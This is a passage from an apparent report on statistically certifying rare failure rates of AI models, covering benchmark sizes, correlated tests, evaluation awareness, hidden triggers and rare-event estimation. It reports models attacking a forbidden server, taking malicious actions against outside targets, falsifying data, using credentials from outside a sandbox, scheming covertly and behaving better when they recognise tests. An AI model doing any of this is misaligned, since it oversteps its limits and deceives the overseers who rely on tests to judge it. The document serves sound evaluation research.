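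A cost ratio of 100 is hard to reconcile with an acceptable failure rate that is half the unsafe one. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, releasing the acceptable model does half as much harm as releasing the unsafe one. Wrongly releasing the unsafe model can then be 100 times as costly as delaying the acceptable one only if the cost of delay exceeds the acceptable model's expected harm by about 1%, which would be an odd coincidence. A large cost ratio makes more sense when the acceptable model causes almost no harm, and the number of tests needed is then about half of Kaur's figure.

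### Eight benchmarks and nine disclosures

Kaur audited what eight widely used benchmarks could show at their actual sizes. The first task was to detect the difference between a model that fails 1 time in 100 and one that fails 1 time in 200. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. None of the eight benchmarks reaches 80%. The chance is 15% with XSTest, which has 250 prompts, 23% with AdvBench, and 59% with SafetyBench, which has 2,100 prompts.

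Showing that a single model's failure rate is below 1 in 100 is easier, because it takes only 299 clean tests at 95% confidence. Seven of the eight benchmarks are large enough for this, but none can show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 73% chance of completing the 313 prompts of another benchmark, StrongREJECT, without a harmful answer.

The audit evaluates the sizes of the benchmarks rather than their quality. Kaur assumed the failure rates, used the same ones for all eight benchmarks, and calls them defensible rather than authoritative. The benchmarks also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much. SafetyBench tests knowledge about safety with multiple-choice questions. Its 2,100 questions are a Chinese-language subset from which its makers removed items with highly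 sensitive keywords. Even a perfect score on SafetyBench, the largest benchmark in the audit, therefore cannot show how often a model gives harmful answers.

Kaur also reviewed nine reports that AI developers published with their models between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in all nine included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and tests, and none of the reports described how the tests depended on one another.

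Even exact counts can leave the failure rate unclear. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic wrote that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that do so. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the rate that users experience is the rate per response. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five harmful responses, so the observed rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

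Outsiders often cannot check the scoring either. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 99% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. The developer typically publishes neither the jailbreaks nor the rules for judging the answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that inconsistent judging rules make safety claims harder to compare and rely on.

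Kaur proposes that developers report the exact counts, the detection rates and the likelihood ratio for each kind of harm. If they suspect that a failure rate is too low for any feasible benchmark to certify, they should say so and name the other evidence they rely on.

### System cards in late 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra gives more of these numbers than the reports in Kaur's review. It also compares Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed many of the same tests and so is a rough positive control.

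OpenAI tested the models on extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier route to the answer on a server they were not supposed to attack. Sol attacked the server in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. Even ten clean runs would be 3,200 times as likely from a model that never attacks as from one with Sol's rate, so the test is excellent evidence that Astra did not share Sol's behaviour there. But ten clean runs would barely change the odds between a model that never attacks and one that attacks once in 1,000 runs, multiplying them by only 1.01. Six days after publishing the report, OpenAI added a clarification that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

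Another test in the same report supports this. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as submitting harmful code to a software project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it still took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

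Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, ran Astra through a simulated research task 10,000 times. Astra falsified data in 17 of those runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. At Astra's rate, a test of only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsified data.

OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. An automated monitor assigned the flags by judging the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the improvement could therefore be a drop in detection. If the monitor were half as likely to catch misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, the two models' true rates would be about equal. Neither model received a flag at the highest level of severity. That result favours a rate of 1 in 20,000 over 1 in 10,000 by a factor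 of 15, but favours 1 in 200,000 over 1 in 100,000 by a factor of only 1.3.

Anthropic also measured a common failure when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

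Both companies' newest models often suspected that they were being tested. Astra voiced this suspicion in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned, and Apollo concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2's suspicions made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In Kaur's terms, this suspicion can lower q₁ for the real target while leaving it unchanged for the positive control. Suppose a campaign normally exposes 90% of unsafe models, but half of all unsafe models recognise the test and behave well. The detection rate falls to 45%. If q₀ is still 10%, a campaign that exposes nothing multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1.6 instead of 9.

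## When tests are correlated or unlike real use

Nearly every calculation so far uses (1 − p)^n as the probability of seeing no failures in n tests, which is valid only if the tests are independent. Treating p as the failure rate in use also requires that the test inputs resemble real ones, that the developer releases the same system it tested, and that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. When these assumptions fail, 10,000 tests without a failure may provide only as much evidence as a few thousand would if the assumptions held, or no evidence at all.

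### Paraphrases and repeated samples

Benchmark writers often produce prompts in families, by rewording a template or moving the same request into a new scenario. Kaur corrects for this grouping with the design effect, a standard tool for surveys that sample people in groups.

Suppose the tests come in groups of m, and let ρ be the correlation between two tests in the same group. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the probability that one test in a group fails, given that another has. If a single test's outcome has variance v, the number of failures in a group has variance mv from the tests themselves, plus m(m − 1)ρv because they tend to fail together. Compared with independent tests, the variance is larger by the factor

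1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which is the design effect. Dividing the number of tests by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would estimate the failure rate equally well.

With 25 paraphrases of each template and a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. If the 10,000 tests in the running example consist of 400 such groups, they are equivalent to about 2,940 independent tests. Each extra paraphrase adds less information than the one before. At the same correlation, a group of 25 is equivalent to 7.4 independent tests, a group of 1,000 is equivalent to 9.9, and no group can exceed 10. A tester who can run only a fixed number of tests therefore learns more from new templates than from more paraphrases.

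Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group. For its report on Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt. The report mentions a flagged prompt that disrupted the model in about half of its answers. If that were typical of the prompts that cause failures, ρ would be about 0.5, and five answers would count as only 1.7 tests.

Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for the upper confidence bound, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate and the exact formula requires a real count of independent tests. With an effective sample size of 2,940, the formula gives a bound of 10.2 in 10,000. The better method gives each group its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. In this example it gives a bound of 6.1 in 10,000, about twice the bound for independent tests. Under this model, a system with a failure rate of 3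 in 10,000 would pass all the tests 23% of the time, compared with 5% if the tests were independent.

For rare failures, the shortcut errs on the side of caution if ρ is right. But testers can't estimate ρ from a record with no failures, because correlation can't be measured when every outcome is the same. They have to estimate ρ from a model that sometimes fails the same tests, or assume a high value.

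### When a clean record lowers confidence

Grouped prompts are a visible source of correlation, but an assessor may also suspect that tests are correlated without knowing how strongly. For example, a failure may corrupt a program's internal state so that its next runs fail too. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include doubts about independence in conservative Bayesian inference.

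They use a model that Klotz published in 1973, in which each outcome depends on the one before. The overall failure rate is still p, but after one failure the next test fails with probability λ. To keep the overall rate at p, the probability of a failure after a pass must be (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). A clean record then has probability

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(n−1).

If λ equals p, the tests are independent and this reduces to (1 − p)^n. If λ is 1, every test repeats the result of the first, and the probability of a clean record is 1 − p however many tests there are. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 99.99% chance of passing every test. This extreme case represents flaws that would make nearly every test pass, such as a judge that overlooks failures or a set of inputs that are too easy.

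In the first paper, the assessor has to specify a full prior for the failure rate. The follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), requires only a few beliefs. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most ε, let φ be the probability that the tests are positively correlated (λ above p), and let b be the limit to certify. If φ is less than 1 − θ, the lowest possible confidence in that limit after n clean tests is approximately

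θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ − φ)e^(−bn) + φ].

The term θe^(−εn) represents good systems. The term with b represents bad systems whose tests are independent, and a clean record soon rules these systems out. The final φ represents bad systems whose tests all come out alike, and it doesn't shrink as n grows.

The table uses Salako and Zhao's baseline, in which the assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to certify a limit of 1 in 10,000. The middle column adds a 1% chance of positive correlation. The last column keeps that 1% chance but assumes the assessor is 75% confident that the rate is exactly zero.

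| Clean tests | Independence certain | 1% chance of correlation | 1% chance of correlation, 75% confidence in zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | 99.996% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.999% | 34% | 98.7% |
| 1 million | Over 99.999% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

In the middle column, confidence peaks at 97.5% after about 54,000 tests and then falls sharply. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests. A bad system with a broken judge would almost certainly pass them all, so a clean record that long is evidence that the judge is broken.

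Salako and Zhao prove that confidence must eventually fall towards zero if the assessor gives some probability to positive correlation and none to a failure rate of exactly zero. How soon it falls depends on the prior. Confidence falls quickly in the table because the worst prior puts all 75% on a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000. An assessor who also considers much lower rates plausible can run many more tests before confidence starts to fall.

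Allowing for a failure rate of zero keeps confidence from falling, since a perfect system would also pass any number of tests. But confidence then levels off at about θ/(θ + φ), or 98.7% here. If the assessor's doubt about independence is as large as 1 − θ, confidence hardly rises from its starting value, because the worst prior pairs every bad failure rate with perfectly correlated tests. Doubts about negative correlation, in which failures tend to alternate with passes, make almost no difference when every test has passed.

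A small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. In one of the papers' examples, a system passes 100,000 tests and the assessor wants 99% confidence. If the tests are certainly independent, the bound is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor gives a probability of just 0.35% to positive correlation, the bound is 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher. This is because 99% confidence allows only a 1% chance of being wrong, and the doubt accounts for most of that chance. More tests of the same kind do not help, but evidence that the tests can detect failures does, for example from a positive control.

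### Why a few failures can reassure more than none

A real failure among passes can also show that the tests are not perfectly correlated. Suppose a system is either good, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and independent tests, or bad, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and perfectly correlated tests, which all pass or all fail. The good system has a 5% chance of passing 300,000 tests and the bad one a 99.99% chance, so a clean record is about 20 times as likely if the system is bad. If three of the tests fail instead, the system cannot be the bad one. The good system would produce exactly three failures 22% of the time.

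A less extreme correlated system could produce this record, but three isolated failures would be unusual because such systems fail in runs. Among correlated systems with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the one most likely to produce the record fails again after 80% of its failures. Even that system is about 300 times less likely to produce the record than the good system is.

In Salako and Zhao's driverless car example, doubt about independence eventually lowers confidence if the record is clean, but confidence keeps rising if a few separated fatal crashes are followed by a long run of safe miles. Crashes on consecutive miles increase the mileage needed more than separated crashes do.

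This recovery requires the assessor to have set a lowest possible failure rate above zero, as with independent tests, and an initial probability of positive correlation below θ. If that probability is θ or higher, every good system is perfectly correlated under the worst prior. A single separated failure then rules out all good systems, and confidence stays at zero whatever happens next.

### A clean record on the wrong inputs

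Independent tests can still come from the wrong distribution. Kaur points out that, without a further assumption, a clean record then places no limit on the failure rate in use. Suppose a model fails on every input of one kind and on no others. If that kind makes up one in a million test inputs but half of real ones, the model has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests, even though it will fail half the time in use.

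The missing assumption must limit how much the two distributions can differ. One useful version is that no kind of input is more than K times as common in use as in testing. The failure rate in use is then at most K times the rate in testing. If K is 10, the bound after 10,000 tests without a failure rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, so restoring the original bound would take ten times as many tests.

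A limit on the overall difference between the distributions is much less useful for rare failures. If the probability of any set of inputs differs by at most one percentage point between testing and use, the failure rate can differ by that much too. The bound then becomes 1.03%, and more testing cannot bring it below 1%.

Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. Measured by shared vocabulary, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to real queries. A comparison based on meaning gave almost the same result. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic, though their designers never intended them to. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

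### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how wrong a tester can be when certain inputs trigger unsafe behaviour. For example, developers might test a driverless car on data containing hardly any snow and then sell it to someone in a snowy region.

Let t be the probability of a trigger input in testing and d its probability in use. Let L be the difference between the failure rates on trigger inputs and on all others. For a tester who runs n independent tests and sees only the model's outputs, the average error in estimating the failure rate in use is, in the worst case, at least

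(dL/4) × (1 − t)^n.

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on trigger inputs:

1. The probability that n tests include no trigger is (1 − t)^n. In that case, the two models produce the same results.
2. Their failure rates in use differ by at least dL. An estimate below the midpoint is wrong by at least dL/2 if the model is unsafe, and an estimate above it is wrong by at least dL/2 if the model is safe.
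3. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, the tester has at least a 50% chance of being on the wrong side. Half of dL/2 is dL/4.

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 of 100,000 tests but 1 of 10 real uses, and the unsafe model always fails on it and never otherwise. After 10,000 tests, the formula gives 0.025 × 0.905, or 2.3 percentage points, about 75 times the usual upper bound of 3 in 10,000. The unsafe model has a 90% chance of passing every test, and would then fail about 10 million times in 100 million uses. Testers would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one trigger.

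The theorem assumes that the tester knows nothing about real inputs and that the unsafe model can be detected only on trigger inputs. It shows that a clean record alone cannot rule out such a model, but Srivastava says explicitly that it does not show that ordinary trained models behave this way.

Choosing each test in response to earlier answers does not remove the problem in the worst case. Srivastava scatters the triggers over the possible inputs so randomly that every new query has the same probability t of hitting one, whatever the tester has learned. The worst-case error is then at least

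(tL/4) × (1 − nt).

This result is much weaker in practice, because triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. With the same numbers, the guaranteed error is only about 2 in a million, so the result does not show that an adaptive tester must miss a failure that is common in use. But Srivastava also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models can behave unsafely in use without any efficient tester being able to detect this from their inputs and outputs alone.

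Testers with access to a model's internals can use a probe, a classifier that reads the internal state and reports whether a trigger is active. Let γ be the share of triggers that the probe detects minus its share of false alarms. Srivastava shows that the number of samples sufficient to estimate the failure rate in use to within an error of e, with at most a probability η of missing by more, is

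18 ln(12/η) / (γ²e²).

For γ = 0.8, an error of one percentage point and η = 5%, this comes to about 1.5 million samples. They must include inputs from real use, which the theorem about ordinary testing assumes testers do not have. By a standard inequality, running the model on such inputs and scoring its answers would achieve the same precision with about 18,000 samples. The advantage in Srivastava's comparison therefore comes mainly from access to real inputs. A probe could still be valuable if it revealed a trigger that testers could look for directly.

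### Updates after testing

A test record describes the version tested, but developers often keep changing a model after release. Salako and Zhao note that their statistical model cannot represent such updates because it assumes a fixed failure rate and correlation.

Evidence from the old version can carry over if the developer assumes a limit on the size of the change. If an update turns at most 1 in 1,000 uses from a pass into a failure, the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 13 in 10,000. But without new tests, such a limit is hard to justify for a neural network, because training on one behaviour can alter others. A weaker assumption is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues proved that this does not justify treating the old version's record as the new version's own.

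An update can also change how a model behaves in tests. The rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to an Anthropic report cited in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

Attempts to fix a failure can have this side effect too. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that aimed to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of their own. The training reduced covert misbehaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. A developer who repeats the old tests after such training could see fewer failures even if the failure rate in use has not changed.

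### Tests that the model recognises

A model that recognises when it is being tested can behave differently, even if the test prompts are otherwise typical of real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about where a transcript came from and combined the answers into a score. They calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%, and the models ranged from 76% to 89%. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

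These figures show what models can do when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted or act on it. The transcripts of real use came from public sources, which may not match any company's traffic. The style of the model that wrote a transcript also affected the scores, and correcting for this changed the measurements.

Models' spontaneous remarks are an even less complete guide to whether they recognize a test. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one evaluation, far less often than GPT-6 Astra did in Apollo's tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open-weight models, whose parameters are public, almost never mentioned being tested in a set of simulated workplace scenarios. It warns that reading a model's output will miss cases where the model recognizes a test and acts on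 that without saying so.

Most of the evidence suggests that recognizing a test makes models look safer than they are. Bharadwaj describes work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute which found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link such statements with more refusals, and experiments in which researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being tested.

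The size of the effect is disputed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when a reasoning model states that a prompt is a test, this has little effect on what it then does. Both findings can be true, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, or say so without acting on it.

Tests can also overstate the failure rate in use. *EvalDetectBench* points out that a model may misbehave because it has inferred that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of ability than when it treated them as tests of safety. A test of harmful requests that looks like a test of ability could therefore also overstate the rate.

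If a model has passed every test, the dangerous bias is that it behaves better in tests than in use, because its clean record is then weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. If it behaves worse in tests, the clean record is more reassuring, because such a model would tend to fail in tests.

How far the upper bound is too low depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognises a random half of 10,000 tests and never fails those, the other 5,000 still count, and the bound doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000. If it recognises 90%, the bound is 3 in 1,000. But recognition is unlikely to be random, since the scenarios most likely to make a model misbehave may also look the most artificial. If the model recognises exactly the tests it would otherwise have failed, the clean record places no limit on its failure rate in use. This is Srivastava's problem again, where the trigger is the absence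 of any sign of a test.

Testers have tried to make tests harder for models to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated workplace for coding agents, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models tested could not reliably tell the simulation's transcripts from real ones. Hua and colleagues instead trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. They knew what the hidden behaviour was because they had trained the model to have it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

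## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

A passed test shows that one answer was acceptable, but not how close the model came to giving a bad one. Several methods get more information from each test. Some use the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, some make failures more common during testing and then correct the estimate, and some replace most of the tests with proofs. Each relies on an assumption that ordinary sampling does not need.

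The methods also differ in whether they produce a guarantee, an estimate or a forecast. A guarantee is wrong in at most a stated share of repetitions if its assumptions hold. An estimate is a best guess at the failure rate. A forecast extends a trend beyond the test data to predict what will happen in use.

| Method | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecasting | Forecast | The riskiest prompts in use continue the trend of the riskiest prompts in testing |
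| Importance sampling | Estimate | The altered sampling reaches every important way of failing |
| Proof plus sampling | Guarantee | The proofs are sound and the distribution of inputs in use is known |
| Adaptive auditing | Guarantee when it finds a failure | A pass says something about the system only if the auditor's search would have found any failure |

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

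A model that refuses a prompt once may still give a harmful answer on a later attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always output its most probable next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

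Jones and colleagues call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a test set to predict the highest ones in use:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, the tester can calculate p exactly from the probabilities the model gives to each word. If many different answers would count, the tester has to sample answers repeatedly.
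2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. Among 1,000 prompts, about one in 1,000 reaches the highest score, about two in 1,000 reach the second highest, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
5. For a deployment with n prompts, set S to 1/n. The forecast for the highest score is then −(ln n + b)/a, which the tester converts back to a probability.

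The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which ln S falls in a straight line.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. If the relationship is a straight line on this scale, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6.

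| Number of prompts | Forecast for the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 such prompts would almost certainly see no failures. But according to the forecast, a million prompts would probably include one that fails about once in 15 attempts.

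### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely Claude models were to give specific harmful outputs. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows their average errors as factors, converted from orders of magnitude.

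| Quantity forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure in use | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In one favourable setting, where 900 prompts were used to make forecasts for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The extreme-value method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

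A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key ingredient or term, so the researchers had to estimate elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling. The typical error in the highest probability was only a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in open-ended work.

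These experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. In the running example, 10,000 test prompts would therefore support a forecast for 10 million uses, a tenth of the planned 100 million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but checking this would take millions to billions of test prompts.

The test prompts and the deployment prompts came from the same distribution, and the forecasts have no error margins. Because the line depends on only ten prompts, using a different test set can noticeably change the forecasts.

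### When forecasts run too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate the forecast's error into parts. One part is sampling noise from which prompts happen to be in the test set, and it tends to make the forecast too high when the scores are placed in the usual way. Another part comes from the shape of the tail. The forecast is too low if risk scores rise faster than a straight line as prompts become rarer, and too high if they level off.

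The third part appears when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set happens to lack. The line then describes only the common kinds, so the forecast can be far too low. A better curve cannot fix this if scores on the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones. The problem can arise even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, because the test set is smaller.

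Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others. The error is still worrying because the second set was only eight times the size of the first.

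Their remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast results on the deployment set, and update the model to reduce the error. This training could make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one such run, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore lets a prompt's score influence training only in the direction that lowers that prompt's risk.

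One experiment tested this on a model instructed never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against that model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. This training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen in training, compared with less than sixfold for training the model simply to leak less. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

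A certifier can't rely on this for kinds of failure nobody has thought of, because the training prompts have to include the rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum tested only kinds they had trained on. Training against a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of risk. Their score covered only the first word of the answer, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the answer. They checked 8,064 longer answers from larger models and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

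### Importance sampling

A tester can also make failures common on purpose and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. The tester draws samples from an altered distribution q in which failures are more likely than under the original distribution p. Each failure y then counts as p(y)/q(y) of a failure instead of one. With N samples, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × the sum of p(y)/q(y) over all failures.

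Suppose a model begins its answer to a certain request with "Sure" once in 10,000 times. Half of the answers that begin this way are harmful, and no others are, so the model's failure rate on that request is 1 in 20,000. The tester alters the model so that it begins with "Sure" half the time, without changing how it continues from there.

1. Beginning with "Sure" is now 5,000 times as likely as before, so each harmful answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.
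2. In 1,000 samples, about 500 answers begin with "Sure" and about 250 are harmful.
3. The estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is correct.

The standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 6.7 million answers to be as precise.

Suppose the original model has a second way to fail. Once in 1,000 times it begins with "Certainly", and the answer is then always harmful. This raises the true failure rate 21-fold, to 1.05 in 1,000. If the altered model begins with "Certainly" only once in a million times, there is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 samples will. The tester will then report 1 in 20,000 again, and the 250 harmful answers will all be consistent with one another. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, a single answer beginning with "Certainly" counts as 1,000 failures and raises the estimate to about 100%. The method is right on average,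 but almost every individual result is 21 times too low.

To guarantee a bound, a tester must know that the alteration makes every possible failure at least K times as likely. N samples without a failure then give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/(KN), K times lower than with ordinary sampling. But a tester can rarely show that the alteration does this for failures nobody has seen. Taking half the samples from the original model ensures that K is at least one half, which prevents cases like the one above. The guaranteed bound is then about 6/N, twice as high as with ordinary sampling.

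### From single words to whole answers

Much of the recent work on language models builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). The paper tests methods for estimating how often a given word is a model's top prediction for the next word, using three very small models and random input text. Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times to measure the true probabilities, then selected words with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

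The importance sampling methods in this comparison used the model's gradients to find inputs that made it more likely to produce a chosen word, which counted as the failure. The other approach never has to find an input that triggers the failure. It splits the model's internal state on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so that 65,000 real states yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, then counts how many of these would produce the word. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

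Importance sampling did better overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton point out that finding failures is sometimes infeasible even when their probability is easy to work out. For example, we can calculate the probability of a chosen output of the cryptographic function SHA-256 by treating its output as random, even though nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.

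Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models again and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest words because it found no input that produced them. Recombining internal states avoided zeros but tended to give estimates that were too high.

Their own method, multilevel splitting, estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. It starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the word, makes varied copies of them and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each stage, so nine stages that each keep one state in ten would give 1 in a billion. The method draws the states from a fitted distribution, and a poor fit sometimes made its estimates much too low. It was usually the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates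 counted equally, but the recombination method did better when underestimates counted more heavily. A certifier has reason to prefer the second measure, because the most dangerous error is an estimate of zero for a failure that does occur.

Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of whole harmful answers rather than single words. They compared a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and used the difference to push the model towards unsafe answers. Sampling from the altered model matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters and depends on an automated judge.

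It also produced much lower estimates that nobody has checked. For one request to the model Phi-4, it estimated the probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm a rate that low, and the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answers. A harmless-looking rewording of the Phi-4 request raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. A very low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when users word the same request differently.

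Such estimates can supply the elicitation probabilities for an extreme-value forecast, which Jones and colleagues had found took a lot of computation to measure. Angell and colleagues tried this on 7,725 reworded requests. They used 30% of the requests to predict the risk on the other 70%, and the predictions were good, although they extrapolated to a set little more than twice as large.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of events as rare as 1 in a billion and checks the estimates against reference values obtained separately. The method retrains a copy of the model to make the event more likely, while penalising changes that would concentrate on a few easy ways of producing it. It needs no examples of the event, but it does need a signal that points towards it. If the feared event is an agent gaining extra permissions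 and then deleting important data, the signal could be how likely the agent is to issue a delete command.

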